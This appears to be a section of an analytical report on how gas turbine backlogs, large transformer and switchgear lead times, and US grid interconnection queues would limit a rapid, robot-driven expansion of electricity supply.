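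Dividing GE Vernova's 116 GW backlog by its current output of 20 GW a year gives a wait slightly longer than the one quoted, because output is rising. The company plans to deliver 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. If it delivers 20 GW a year until the end of 2027 and 27 GW in 2029, it will have delivered 111 GW by the end of 2030. The rest of the backlog would leave the factory in early 2031, which is consistent with Strazik's statement that the company has sold most of its output through 2030.

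Penrod (2026), in *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*, gives the wait for a Siemens Energy turbine as three years or more. The company's firm orders alone, 69 GW in June 2026, equal four and a half years of output at the rate before its planned expansion. It plans to raise its capacity for large turbines from about 35 a year to about 50 in the fiscal year that began in October 2026. If shipments rise in the same proportion, to 22 GW a year, it will clear those orders by about September 2029, a little over three years after the June count.

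GE Vernova estimates that a heavy-duty turbine may need 18 months of work on site after shipment, so machines it ships in 2030 or 2031 should start producing power in 2032 or 2033. Smaller jet-derived turbines can be running in about six months, which makes them useful as a stopgap.

Buyers willing to try a less established supplier can sometimes avoid the longest queues. Pacifico Energy, a developer of power for data centers in Texas, ordered eight 78 MW turbines from Ansaldo, which had been absent from the US generation market for more than 30 years. Ansaldo announced in July 2026 that the first equipment would arrive in 2027. Such orders help individual projects more than the industry, since the eight turbines total only 624 MW.

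### How firm the demand is

Together, the three largest makers had 157 GW of firm orders and 89 GW of reservations in June. The reservations are less certain because some customers may be holding slots without a project, hoping to find one or sell the slot at a profit. The public backlog totals don't separate these reservations from those backed by projects.

If a quarter of GE Vernova's reservations lapsed, its queue would shrink by 16 GW, about six months of output at the 2030 rate. If all of them lapsed, the company would clear the remaining 53 GW around the end of 2028 instead of early 2031. Speculative reservations could therefore account for at most about two years of its queue.

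Most reservations probably turn into orders. Siemens Energy aims to convert its reservations within six to 12 months on average, S&P Global reports, and its firm backlog grew from about 60 GW in March to 69 GW in June. GE Vernova says about 80 percent of its contracted volume is for traditional power companies and 20 percent for data centers, so a fall in AI investment alone would not empty its order book. But some of those power companies are buying turbines to serve data centers, so the 20 percent figure probably understates GE Vernova's dependence on AI.

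Buyers who reserve now also pay more. Strazik said in January 2026 that prices in reservation agreements were 10 to 20 points above those in the existing backlog, according to Reportify's *GE Vernova Q4 Earnings Call Highlights*. Siemens Energy says it chooses projects selectively and puts "value over volume". Higher prices help determine who gets the next turbine, but they increase supply only if manufacturers and their suppliers use the money to expand.

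### How far the makers plan to expand

BloombergNEF's *Global Gas Turbine Manufacturing Outlook* counts 44 assembly plants belonging to 26 manufacturers. It finds that announced expansions would add 35 GW of annual output and bring the total to 102 GW by 2030, which implies about 67 GW today. The three largest manufacturers account for 66 percent of today's output, or 44 GW, close to the roughly 43 GW in the table above. They also account for 28 GW of the planned increase, nearly all of it at existing plants.

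Luckow gives a lower figure, an increase of roughly 30 percent by 2030. The makers' plans fit BloombergNEF's figure better. GE Vernova intends to go from 20 to 30 GW a year. Mitsubishi expects to raise shipments of its combined-cycle equipment by at least 30 percent by fiscal 2028 and is considering a further increase of 50 percent or more. But Moses Sutton, a BNP Paribas analyst cited by Jaffe, thinks GE Vernova's expansion to 30 GW depends on firming up future orders. If GE Vernova stopped at 24 GW and the other makers kept to their plans, the industry would reach about 96 GW.

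Turbine makers have found several ways to increase output from their existing factories. Mitsubishi used to assemble turbines in the order customers bought them, which meant switching between models often. It now plans to make five to ten of the same model in a row to lose less time on changeovers. GE Vernova had installed 325 production machines across its gas factories by July 2026 and expected to have almost 400 by the end of the year. It hired and trained workers about a year before it raised output from 15 to 20 GW. Castings and forgings due in 2027 will be used in 2028, when it plans to build more turbines.

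Assembly plants are only part of the constraint. BloombergNEF places the limiting factors before final assembly, and lists single-crystal blades, forgings, specialty alloys, generators, control systems and skilled labour among its concerns. Makers of smaller turbines derived from jet engines also compete with aircraft makers for the same parts.

An increase from 67 to 102 GW over about four years is growth of 11 percent a year, a doubling time of six or seven years. An economy that doubled every year and relied on gas for its electricity would need annual turbine production to reach 134 GW after one year and 1,072 GW after four. The 102 GW that the industry hopes to make in 2030 would run only about eight million robots and their factories, assuming the middle estimate of 11 kW per robot and a capacity factor of 90 percent. Adding steam turbines would raise the number of robots by up to about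 half.

### The boom and bust of the early 2000s

Turbine makers plan to expand only modestly, partly because their last big expansion ended badly. In the 1990s the United States opened much of its electricity generation to competition, and independent developers rushed to build gas plants. The table shows roughly how much US gas-fired capacity grew each year.

| Year | Growth in US gas-fired capacity |
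|---|---|
| 2000 | 25 GW |
| 2001 | 33 GW |
| 2002 | 60 GW |
| 2003 | 43 GW |
| 2004 | 16 GW |
| 2005 | 12 GW |

According to Turbomachinery International's *Myth* (2025), an article by the engineers Klaus Brun and Rainer Kurz, investors overreacted to deregulation and built too many power plants. The annual value of gas turbine production reached $32 billion in inflation-adjusted dollars, then fell to $8 billion in 2003. New plants kept opening that year because developers were still installing turbines they had received earlier. Production recovered to around $20 billion in 2009 and 2010, then demand fell again, by about half.

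Each slump left the industry less able to respond to the next surge because manufacturers shut factories and experienced workers retired or left for steadier jobs. Brun and Kurz argue that rebuilding this workforce takes years even with better training and AI tools, and that extra shifts can raise output only slightly in the meantime. To build new factories, manufacturers and their suppliers both need permits, sites near skilled workers, and machine tools that other industries also want.

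Demand forecasts differ enough to make such an investment risky. Mitsubishi expects worldwide orders to average about 70 GW a year over the next five years, while Siemens Energy puts the annual market for turbines above 10 MW at 110 to 120 GW. If the industry could make 102 GW a year, nearly a third of its capacity would sit idle under Mitsubishi's forecast, but it would be unable to meet demand under Siemens Energy's. Luckow expects additions of gas-fired capacity to peak at 96 GW in 2030 and then settle at about 60 GW a year. Orders remain strong for now. Customers ordered 38 GW in a single quarter of 2026, according to *Rekordquartal!: Gasturbinen-Boom bei Siemens Energy* (2026), more than twice what the industry can make in that time.

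Buyers can take over some of the risk. GE Vernova says customers' down payments are funding its expansion to 30 GW. A government or a robot company that badly wanted turbines could also pay for the foundries and forging presses, whether or not anyone would need them ten years later. Manufacturers would then have much less reason to delay expansion, although they would still have to train workers and qualify suppliers.

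The boom also shows how quickly deliveries can rise. Annual growth in US gas-fired capacity went from 25 to 60 GW in the two years to 2002, a doubling time of about 19 months. Perhaps 45 GW of the 2002 growth came from gas turbines and the rest from the steam turbines attached to them. That 45 GW is about two-thirds of the gas turbine capacity the whole world can now make in a year.

World output probably rose more slowly than American installations, because makers could divert machines to the United States from other markets. Some makers may also have started with idle factory space, and the fastest growth lasted only two years. Even so, the industry once came fairly close to doubling its deliveries to the United States every year, with human workers and ordinary commercial incentives. The 11 percent annual growth in today's plans is therefore well below the fastest growth the industry could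 achieve, at least until it ran short of castings and forgings.

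## Large transformers and switchgear

A power station with a finished turbine cannot send electricity to the grid until its step-up transformer and switchgear arrive. In the second quarter of 2025, American buyers waited an average of 143 weeks for a generator step-up transformer and 128 weeks for other power transformers, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025), a market study. Building a transformer takes a small fraction of that time.

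### Why large transformers are so big

Each turn of wire around a transformer's core adds a voltage that depends on the size of the core and how fast the magnetic field in it alternates:

volts per turn = 4.44 × frequency × core cross-section × peak magnetic field

Designers usually keep the magnetic field in a transformer's core near 1.7 tesla, because the steel saturates not far above that. At that field, a core with a cross-section of one square metre gives about 450 volts per turn on a 60-hertz grid. The winding for one phase of a 500-kilovolt line has 289 kilovolts across it, so it needs about 640 turns. A 20-kilovolt winding on the same core needs 44. A thinner core would use less steel but need more turns of copper. The largest transformers weigh several hundred tonnes.

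Large transformers also need a lot of insulation and cooling. A 500-megawatt transformer that loses only 0.5 percent of the power passing through it gives off 2.5 megawatts of heat. Oil in the tank insulates the coils and carries this heat to radiators on the outside. The conductors pass through the tank wall inside insulated columns called bushings.

### From drawing to delivery

The buyer first specifies the voltages, the power rating and often the noise limit and dimensions. Engineers then design the coils to withstand lightning surges and the forces of a short circuit, and the buyer checks the drawings. For a new design, this typically takes a few months.

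Workers build a transformer's core from thin, insulated sheets of electrical steel because the alternating magnetic field would drive wasteful currents around a solid block. Machines cut the sheets, and Virginia Transformer's *E-Stacker* describes how stacking sheets of different widths gives the core a nearly circular cross-section. Round coils fit closely around this shape.

Winding the coils depends much more on skilled manual work. The conductor in a large coil is a cable of separately insulated copper strands that swap positions along its length, according to AVEVA's *How to build a power transformer*. Swapping positions spreads the current evenly among the strands. The winders must keep the coil tight, cross the strands at the right points and line up the spacers that leave channels for the oil. Crews then lower the finished coils over the core, close the top of the core and connect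 the leads.

The paper and pressboard insulation naturally holds 8 to 10 percent water by weight, which weakens it and makes it age faster, according to Virginia Transformer. The assembly goes into a chamber where hot solvent vapour heats it and a vacuum draws the water out, usually over several days. The target is less than 0.5 percent moisture, according to *Reliable Manufacturing Process* (Vir, 2024), training slides from the manufacturer Prolec GE Waukesha. Drying five tonnes of insulation would remove roughly 400 kilograms of water.

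Workers retighten the dried assembly and put it in its tank quickly, before it can absorb moisture from the air. They pump in oil under vacuum to avoid trapping bubbles, then leave it to soak into the insulation. They then test the transformer with voltages well above those in normal service and with pulses that imitate lightning. A unit that fails may have to be taken apart and rewound, which can add months.

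Vir gives a typical production cycle of 20 to 80 days, and 80 days is 9 percent of a 128-week wait. The largest units probably take longer, but even 160 days would be only 16 percent of the average wait for a step-up transformer. The rest of the wait is for design, materials and, above all, a production slot.

The factory usually ships a large transformer without its oil and bushings to reduce its weight and size. It may still need a special railcar and a route with strong enough bridges. Utilities told GAO that moving one can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, on top of a purchase price of up to $10 million. Recorders on the unit show whether it was damagingly jolted on the way. On site, a crew typically spends several weeks refitting the bushings, refilling the oil and testing the transformer.

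### Measured lead times

According to Power Magazine, transformer lead times were generally 30 to 60 weeks before the pandemic, and shorter for designs a factory had built before. Lead times for large units reached 120 to 130 weeks by the end of 2023. Schwartz's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US* puts them at about 150 weeks in 2024. The table shows Wood Mackenzie's figures for 2025. The last column is the percentage by which annual US demand exceeded supply.

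| Equipment | Lead time, Q1 2025 (weeks) | Lead time, Q2 2025 (weeks) | Demand growth, 2019–2025 | Excess of demand over supply, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator step-up transformers | 148 | 143 | 274% | 100% |
| Power transformers | 138 | 128 | 116% | 39% |
| Switchgear | 47 | 44 | 95% (high voltage), 62% (medium) | 36% (high voltage), 15% (medium) |
| Three-phase pad-mounted transformers | 30 | 46 | 69% | 13% |
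| Single-phase pad-mounted transformers | 20 | 24 | 44% | 8% |
| Wire and cable | 12 | 14 | 109% | 8% |

Pad-mounted transformers are the metal boxes that serve individual buildings or streets. The lead time for the three-phase kind, which supplies factories and data centers, rose by more than half in one quarter.

Rising demand only partly explains the long waits. Demand for wire and cable grew almost as much as demand for power transformers, yet buyers could get wire in about three months. Wire comes in standard types that machines can make continuously, so its makers can add output more easily. They had also announced almost $1.7 billion of new capacity, about as much as all transformer makers supplying North America combined.

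The figures published in 2026 are less detailed and show no clear improvement. The American Public Power Association reports that Wood Mackenzie put lead times for critical data-center components at 18 to 36 months. In November, the Climate Leadership Council's *Grid Supply Chain Security* (2026) gave an average of 130 weeks (2.5 years) for transformers, though that number may rest on older data. A commentary in Fortune (2026) said lead times were still lengthening in March. Waits for large units therefore seem to have fallen a little from their 2024 peak and then stayed well above two years.

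Lead times also vary widely around the average. One American factory quoted five years in 2024, according to *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a draft report by NIAC, a council that advises the US president on infrastructure. Wolken of Hitachi Energy, one of the largest transformer makers, told Utility Dive that transmission-scale units take three to six years, with specialised designs at the upper end.

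### Switchgear

When a circuit breaker's contacts separate, current keeps flowing between them as an electric arc, which the breaker has to extinguish. Breakers separate the contacts in a vacuum or an insulating gas, so that the arc goes out when the alternating current next passes through zero and cannot restart. High-voltage breakers need larger gaps and more insulation, and fewer companies make them.

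Switchgear has an average lead time of 44 weeks, so it can arrive long before a transformer ordered on the same day, and its delivery can usually slip considerably without delaying the project. That average covers all voltages, however, and the wait for the highest-voltage equipment may be much longer. Prices rose 50 percent for medium-voltage switchgear and 47 percent for circuit breakers between January 2021 and March 2025, but Wood Mackenzie describes investment in new manufacturing capacity for both as limited. If transformer lead times fell to a year, switchgear could easily become the part that delays a project.

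### Prices, demand and imports

*Transformer troubles*, another Wood Mackenzie analysis, by Thomas, Boucher and Mendrek-Laske, reports that power transformers cost 77 percent more than in 2019 and step-up units 45 percent more. General inflation accounts for part of this. Official US data show that prices rose roughly 40 percent after inflation between 2020 and 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Electricity Distribution Transformers*.

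Schwartz finds that manufacturers' margins on power transformers quadrupled after 2020 and now make up about 20 percent of a transformer's cost, and that prices rose by 70 to 75 percent or more. These figures imply that higher margins account for more than a third of the price increase.

Higher prices would do little to deter a buyer in a hurry. Even a 100-megawatt transformer at the top price of $10 million would cost $0.1 million per megawatt, less than 1 percent of the $13.3 million per megawatt that Digital Realty spends on a fully equipped data center. Such a buyer could pay double for an earlier delivery slot with little effect on the project's budget, but another buyer would then wait longer.

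Solar and wind farms account for much of the growth in demand for step-up transformers. They have lower capacity factors than conventional plants, so they need more step-up capacity to deliver the same energy. In NIAC's comparison, solar farms needed about five times as much as a conventional plant. Replacing old transformers also adds to demand, since the average large power transformer in the United States was 38 years old in 2020.

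Imports supply about 80 percent of US power transformers and 50 percent of the smaller distribution transformers. Mexico accounts for 34 percent of the import value, according to the Climate Leadership Council. *US Ban on Chinese Power Equipment Threatens $22 Billion Import Market* (Kizhakedath, September 2026) reported new US restrictions on foreign-made equipment for the high-voltage grid. Such restrictions could lengthen US lead times even if world output were growing quickly.

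The shortage extends beyond the United States. *Global Transformer Shortage in 2026* (Fazal, 2026) cites a McKinsey estimate that Europe and North America needed 914 gigavolt-amperes (GVA) of power transformers in 2025 and made 566 GVA. One GVA of transformer capacity can carry roughly one gigawatt (GW). The middle estimate of the power needed for 100 million robots and their factories is 1,100 GW. Stepping that power up once and down once would take at least 2,200 GVA of transformers, or almost four years of the two continents' output at the 2025 rate. Building power plants beside the factories they supply could avoid some of this need, and Asian manufacturers could add a great deal of supply. The first million robots would need only about 22 GVA.

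### What limits expansion

Mills make grain-oriented electrical steel by rolling silicon steel into thin sheets and heating it so that its crystals grow in the same direction, which makes the steel easy to magnetise along the length of the sheet. Cleveland-Cliffs is the only American producer, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner. The United States charges a 50 percent tariff on imported steel. Many transformer makers avoid the tariff by importing finished cores from Canada and Mexico, which are exempt under a trade agreement.

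Grain-oriented steel has probably not been the main bottleneck throughout the shortage. Its price almost doubled after the pandemic, but according to Wood Mackenzie, at one point it had fallen by 60 to 70 percent even as the gap between transformer supply and demand was widening. Such a fall would be surprising if a lack of steel had been holding back every factory. A rapid expansion could still run short of this steel because new production lines take years to build. Schwartz notes that lines for amorphous steel, the main alternative, cannot make it.

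Other parts also delay production. Few suppliers make copper conductor to the specifications that large coils require. *Can U.S. High-Voltage Grid Equipment Supply Keep Pace With 765-kV Expansion* (Patel, 2026) reports that bushings had lead times of two years in September 2026. A factory that orders bushings only after receiving the transformer order therefore cannot finish in much less than two years.

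Manufacturers told NIAC that a lack of workers was one of the largest obstacles to raising output. Some factories are in rural areas with few people to hire, and the work takes a lot of training. Some plants could raise output without new machinery by adding a shift, if they could staff it. Robots that could wind coils might therefore increase production fairly quickly, until the ovens, test bays or parts supplies reached their limits.

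Beyond that point, the factories would need more machines. Bruno Melles, who runs Hitachi Energy's transformer business, says in pv magazine's *Global energy transition hits a hardware bottleneck* that factory equipment takes two to four years to procure, especially the advanced systems used for large power transformers. A manufacturer that decided to expand at the end of 2026 might receive its machines between late 2028 and late 2030, and would still have to install them and prove that its products work. Part of that wait is presumably a backlog of orders, which the machine builders could shorten by expanding their own capacity.

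Manufacturers have also been reluctant to invest. Those that expanded during the US housing boom of 2004 to 2007 suffered badly in the financial crisis that followed. Eva Gonzalez Isla of BloombergNEF told pv magazine that demand for grid equipment had been fairly flat over the past decade and that some factories had closed.

### Announced expansions

Manufacturers are nonetheless building. The table lists some of the largest projects, mostly from Fazal and Power Magazine's *Transformers in 2026*.

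| Company and place | Investment | Planned output | Expected start |
|---|---|---|---|
| HD Hyundai Electric, Alabama | $200 million | 30 percent more US production | 2026 |
| Siemens Energy, Charlotte, North Carolina | $421 million | its first large transformers made in the US | early 2027 |
| Eaton, South Carolina | $340 million | three-phase transformers | 2027 |
| Hitachi Energy, Karjan, India | about $220 million | large and direct-current transformers | fiscal 2027–28 |
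| GE Vernova, Hai Phong, Vietnam | $200 million | mainly direct-current transmission transformers | 2028 |
| Hitachi Energy, South Boston, Virginia | $457 million | the largest US plant for large power transformers | 2028 |
| Hitachi Energy, Gallman, Mississippi | $528 million | more than twice the output of the plant it replaces | 2029 |
| Siemens Energy, India | about $225 million | 30 GVA of extra capacity | 2030–2032 |

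Hitachi Energy is spending C$270 million to nearly triple its output of large transformers in Varennes, Quebec. In 2025, Wood Mackenzie forecast that the US shortfall of step-up transformers would shrink from more than 700 that year to 140 in 2030, and that the shortfall of other power transformers would shrink from about 7,400 to 1,100. The forecast improvement was partly due to an expected fall in renewable construction, so faster growth in data centers could undo some of it.

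Money is unlikely to be the obstacle to expanding transformer production. Siemens Energy's Indian project costs about $7.5 million per GVA of annual capacity. At that rate, doubling Europe and North America's annual output of 566 GVA would cost about $4.2 billion, roughly a third of the price of a one-gigawatt data center. New American factories may cost several times as much, and the estimate leaves out steel mills and parts suppliers. Even at five times the Indian cost, the total would be about $21 billion.

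The time it takes to add factory capacity is a bigger problem. Siemens Energy approved its Indian expansion in February 2026 and expects production to start four to six years later. Hitachi Energy plans to complete its Mississippi project in about three years. At that pace, an industry doubling its output every year would have to start building factories three to six doublings before it needed them.

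### How much of the shortage is self-inflicted

Patrick Tarver, who owns the transformer broker Bolt Electrical, told Power Magazine that there is no shortage. He says he can deliver a standard substation transformer of any voltage class 12 to 14 months after the customer approves the initial drawings, and for less than the largest manufacturers charge. Tarver blames utilities' approved-supplier lists and purchasing rules, which keep them from considering other makers.

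Tarver's figure is not directly comparable with Wood Mackenzie's, because he counts from the approved drawings and Wood Mackenzie counts from the order. But a few months of design work would not explain a gap of more than a year. Some factories outside the usual lists probably do have earlier slots, though Tarver profits from persuading buyers of this. His offers show that some customers can get a transformer sooner, but not that enough spare capacity exists for everyone. Utilities also have good reason to check a new supplier, since they expect a transformer to last for decades and its failure can black out a large area.

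Defensive ordering is easier to document. pv magazine reports that some developers pay a premium for production slots before they have chosen a site. Utilities stockpiled small pole-mounted transformers in 2022 and 2023, then ordered fewer, and lead times shortened. Large units are more expensive and harder to reuse elsewhere, so buyers have less reason to hoard them, but they can still reserve slots they may not need.

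Duplicate and speculative orders probably lengthen the wait without being its main cause. At today's output, they would have to make up 61 percent of the backlog to explain the whole increase in lead times from an average of about 50 weeks in 2021 to 128 weeks. If they made up a fifth of the backlog, cancelling them would still leave a wait of about 102 weeks.

Customised designs may matter more, because each new design takes up engineers' time and prevents a factory from repeating the same work. The United States has more than 80,000 types of distribution transformer, by one estimate in NIAC's report. One large manufacturer told the council that standardisation could raise output at its existing plants by a significant factor, though the report gives no number. The short wait for wire also suggests that standard products are easier to scale, but wire is far simpler in other ways too.

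### Alternatives to a custom-built transformer

Standard designs have helped individual companies. Kaufmann Electric, a German substation builder, uses one transformer design for about 80 percent of its projects, which gives it more flexibility and avoids the long planning phase of custom designs. Standardising across whole grids would be harder, because new transformers have to match existing voltages and fit into existing substations. Standardisation hasn't yet visibly shortened average lead times for large units.

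Refurbished transformers are mainly a stopgap. A repair shop can dry out an old transformer, replace its bushings or rewind its coils, often sooner than a factory can deliver a new one. Some developers use refurbished units until their new ones arrive. Supply depends on how many suitable old transformers become available, and rewinding needs many of the same skilled workers and materials as building a new transformer.

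Solid-state transformers use electronic switches to raise the frequency of the current before it reaches the core. By the formula for volts per turn, a core at 20,000 hertz would need only about 1/330 of the cross-section it needs at 60 hertz. Heating and insulation requirements prevent designers from shrinking it that far, but the units still need much less core steel and copper, and factories could build them from identical modules.

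So far, developers have aimed solid-state transformers mainly at medium voltages and ratings of up to a few megawatts. These devices could eventually replace many of the conventional transformers inside data centers and factories, which would free some manufacturing capacity for other customers. They cannot yet replace the step-up transformer at a 500-megawatt power station. A replacement would need large numbers of power semiconductors and would have to withstand lightning and short circuits for decades.

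## Queues to connect power plants and large users to the grid

A developer with a turbine and a transformer on order still needs permission to connect them to the grid. The median US power plant that started operating in 2025 did so more than five years after its developer requested a connection, according to the American Public Power Association's summary of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's latest annual count. That is about as long as the wait for a large gas turbine. Large users such as factories and data centers go through a separate process with its own queues.

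### A power plant's path through the queue

The developer files a request that states the plant's size, type and connection point. It also pays a deposit and shows that it has the right to use the land. The project then joins the interconnection queue, the list of projects waiting for the grid operator or local utility to study and approve them.

In an impact study, engineers add the plant to a computer model of the grid and check whether its power would overload any line or transformer, even when another line has failed. They also check whether the circuit breakers could interrupt the larger short-circuit currents, and whether the region's generators would stay in step after a fault. If the grid would fail a test, they look for a suitable upgrade, such as heavier wire on a line or another transformer in a substation. They then work out the design, cost and schedule of the upgrades in a facilities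 study.

The developer decides whether the plant is still worth building with its share of those costs. If it is, the developer signs an interconnection agreement, which sets the technical terms and divides the costs. Most construction starts only after that. Reaching an agreement took a median of well over three years in 2025, so the studies and paperwork probably took longer than construction.

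The engineering itself takes much less time. PJM runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, from New Jersey to Illinois, and in Washington, DC. PJM's *Transition Period Interconnection Studies Processing Time and Metrics* (2026) gives average times of 120, 183 and 152 days for the three rounds of impact studies for one group of projects, a total of 15 months. Those projects had all applied by September 2021, but the first round began more than two years later, in January 2024, so much of the lead time was spent waiting for a slot, as with turbines.

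### Restudies and group studies

Many US grid operators used to study projects one at a time, in the order they applied. Suppose a substation has room for another 300 MW, and three plants apply to connect. Plant A (300 MW) uses all the spare capacity and pays for no upgrades. Plant B (200 MW) then needs a new transformer, which costs $40 million. The transformer adds enough capacity for plant C (also 200 MW) to connect without paying for one.

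If plant B's developer withdraws, the engineers have to remove the transformer from the plan and study plant C again. Plant C's developer would then have to pay the whole $40 million and might also withdraw, which would disrupt the studies of plants further down the queue.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, tried to fix this with Order 2023, adopted in July 2023. Grid operators under its authority must now study projects in groups and divide the cost of an upgrade among the plants that need it. If the three plants split the $40 million by size, plant A pays $17 million and the others about $11 million each. If plant B then withdraws, plant A's share rises to $24 million and plant C's to $16 million, whereas under the old rules plant C's bill would have jumped from nothing to $40 million.

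The order also makes it expensive to hold a place in the queue without a serious project. Developers must control 90 percent of the land when they apply and all of it by the facilities study, according to *Queued Up* (Rand, Manderlink and colleagues, 2025), the previous edition of Berkeley Lab's count. They also pay higher deposits, and if they withdraw after signing an interconnection agreement, the penalty can reach 20 percent of the project's assigned upgrade costs. Grid operators face penalties if they finish studies late.

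Groups still lose many of their projects. PJM's group shrank from 306 projects in the first round of studies to 216 in the second and 130 in the third. In the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which covers much of the central United States, developers withdrew 126 projects totalling 28.5 GW from one group after seeing the first results, according to *Queues Are Healing* (2026), a newsletter from the queue-tracking company Interconnection.fyi. Engineers then have to redo the analysis for the remaining projects, but they can do it at set points instead of after every withdrawal.

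### Why a huge queue is not a huge supply

The United States had 2,061 GW of generation and storage waiting for a grid connection at the end of 2025, compared with about 1,320 GW of existing power plants a year earlier. Most of the waiting capacity will probably never be built. Of the capacity that developers asked to connect between 2000 and 2020, only 13 percent was running by the end of 2025, and developers had withdrawn 75 percent.

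The table applies that 13 percent to the main technologies in the queue. The capacity factors are illustrative.

| | In the queue | If 13% is built | Capacity factor | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 253 GW | 33 GW | 90% | 30 GW |
| Solar | 773 GW | 100 GW | 25% | 25 GW |
| Wind | 220 GW | 29 GW | 35% | 10 GW |
| Storage | 749 GW | 97 GW | none | 0 GW |
| **Total** | **1,995 GW** | **259 GW** | | **65 GW** |

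A queue of about 2,000 GW would therefore produce about 65 GW on average, an eighth of what the country generates now. On the middle estimate of 11 kW per robot, that would supply about six million robots and their factories. The 65 GW figure could be too low, because gas projects finish much more often than the others. If developers built half the gas capacity in the queue, average output would be about 150 GW, but the 127 GW of gas plants would require nearly two years of the world's gas turbine production.

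Projects also need permits, financing, equipment and a buyer for their power, and any of these can fall through. More than 40 percent of projects that signed an interconnection agreement have since withdrawn.

Some requests were versions of the same project. In August 2026, Interconnection.fyi noticed that five storage projects of 1.3 GW each had left the queue of the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency in the Pacific Northwest. All five had entered on the same day in November 2023, and two had asked for the same substation. The agency doesn't publish developers' names, but the pattern suggests that one developer was testing several versions of a project.

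### Reform or withdrawal?

The queue peaked at nearly 2,600 GW at the end of 2023. It shrank by 10 percent in 2025, when more than 750 GW withdrew. Order 2023 is meant to make weak projects withdraw, so it is hard to separate the effects of reform and withdrawal on the queue's decline.

The order seems to explain only part of the regional changes in queue size. Wilson (2026), in *US interconnection queue reforms make impact as withdrawn capacity tops 1.8 TW*, reports that California's queue fell from 363 to 182 GW between 2023 and 2026, while the Texas queue, which the order doesn't cover, grew from 245 to 421 GW. This difference seems to be good evidence for reform, but queues also grew in two regions that the order covers, those of SPP and the Midwest's grid operator, MISO.

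PJM's queue fell the most, from 424 GW in 2023 to 31 GW in June 2026, but PJM had paused reviews of new requests in 2022 to clear its backlog. When it resumed reviews, 715 projects totalling more than 200 GW qualified for study. Some of the fall also came in May 2026, when PJM removed 353 old requests, totalling 43 GW, whose developers had not reapplied under the new rules.

Withdrawals from the queues rose from 283 GW in the first half of 2025 to 450 GW in the second. Interconnection.fyi's *Check out the Latest LBNL Queued Up Data (through EOY 2025)* attributes the surge partly to Congress shortening the tax credits for wind and solar power in July 2025, and partly to very large groups of projects in MISO and SPP reaching points where developers had to commit or withdraw.

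The best sign that reform is working is that bad projects leave the queue sooner. Projects that withdrew in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 21 months, compared with 40 months for those that withdrew in 2024. PJM's purge can't explain the drop, because it removed requests from 2022 and 2023, which would have raised the median.

Plants that started operating in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 4.8 years, down from 5.5 years in 2025. Reform explains less of this drop, because most of these plants applied well before Order 2023 took effect.

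A shorter queue helps a growing economy only if more plants get built. According to Interconnection.fyi, about 50 GW of capacity began operating in 2025, roughly 4 percent of the existing fleet. To double the fleet in a year, the United States would have to connect about 26 times as much.

Some developers shorten their wait in the queue by reusing an old connection. The Homer City coal plant in Pennsylvania has closed, but its links to the grid remain, and a developer plans to use the site to supply up to 4.4 GW to data centers. Others add batteries to plants that don't always use their full connection.

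Texas has a quicker procedure for all projects. It studies distant parts of the grid less before connecting a plant, and cuts the plant's output later if the lines are full. Owners accept the risk of losing some sales in exchange for connecting sooner. Projects there connect about two years faster than in the rest of the country, according to a bill summary from the US Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee.

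Great Britain has gone further than the United States in choosing which projects to keep. Its queue had passed 700 GW, many times the country's peak demand. In December 2025 the national system operator, NESO, gave priority to about 283 GW of generation and storage that was ready to build and consistent with the government's plans for 2030 and 2035. American operators mostly test readiness and leave the mix of technologies to developers. The British method clears a queue faster, but if the government had planned only for ordinary growth, NESO would turn away plants that an industrial explosion needed.

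### How a factory gets connected

A factory owner applies to the local utility, which studies whether the substation and lines can carry the extra load and what upgrades they need. The owner then signs an agreement, puts up money and waits for construction. States regulate much of this process, so the rules vary more than they do for power plants.

FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) suggests treating a new industrial or commercial site as a large load if its peak demand is at least 50 MW and it connects at more than 69 kV. Texas sets its threshold at 75 MW. With about 10 kW of factory equipment per robot, a site with 7,500 robots would reach the Texas threshold. Smaller factories on separate sites might avoid the formal process for large loads, but they would still need spare capacity on the local grid.

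#### Texas

Large users' requests to connect to the Texas grid, which ERCOT operates, rose from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to 226 GW by November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. ERCOT (2026) reported that the total had passed 438 GW by mid-2026, with data centers making up nearly 90 percent. The highest demand the Texas grid has ever served is 85.5 GW.

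Very little of this is close to using power. In March 2026 ERCOT had approved about 9 GW to switch on, and 3.9 GW was operating, according to LLI Radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, an unofficial tracker. A developer who wants one 1 GW campus may ask several utilities for a connection and build wherever it gets the earliest date, so five requests for the same campus look like 5 GW of demand. Texas's Senate Bill 6 of 2025 therefore requires large users to disclose "substantially similar" requests elsewhere, prove control of their site and pay at least $100,000 for a screening study, according to Mondaq's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections*.

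ERCOT had studied large users one at a time, so each new project could invalidate earlier studies, as had happened in the power-plant queues. In June 2026 it adopted group studies. In the first group, called Batch Zero, some projects would keep the capacity that earlier studies had allocated to them. Others might get all the capacity they requested, part of it, or none until a later group. ERCOT planned to tell customers their allocations in spring 2027, require financial commitments soon afterwards and publish a final transmission plan that autumn.

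The schedule slipped almost at once. In August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center in the queue, including its ownership, finances and water use (Patel 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). ERCOT stopped work on Batch Zero until it could verify the projects. By late August it was also refusing to let any large load switch on in the meantime, so even a finished factory could have had to wait for the data center audit.

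Texas regulators have also proposed that large users make minimum payments for 20 years, based on the larger of contracted and actual peak demand. Billing would start when the grid capacity became available, even if the site was not yet using power, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queue Update*. The proposal should discourage speculation, but it would also create difficulties for the owner of a factory that might be obsolete in five years.

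#### Northern Virginia and the mid-Atlantic

Dominion Energy serves Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-center market. In 2024 it warned that it expected large new connections to take one to three years longer than the usual three or four, for a total of up to seven years, Axios (2024) reported. The longer wait applied to data centers needing more than 100 MW, but not to projects Dominion had already evaluated, according to Bloomberg's *Data Centers Face Seven-Year Wait for Power Hookups in Virginia* (2024).

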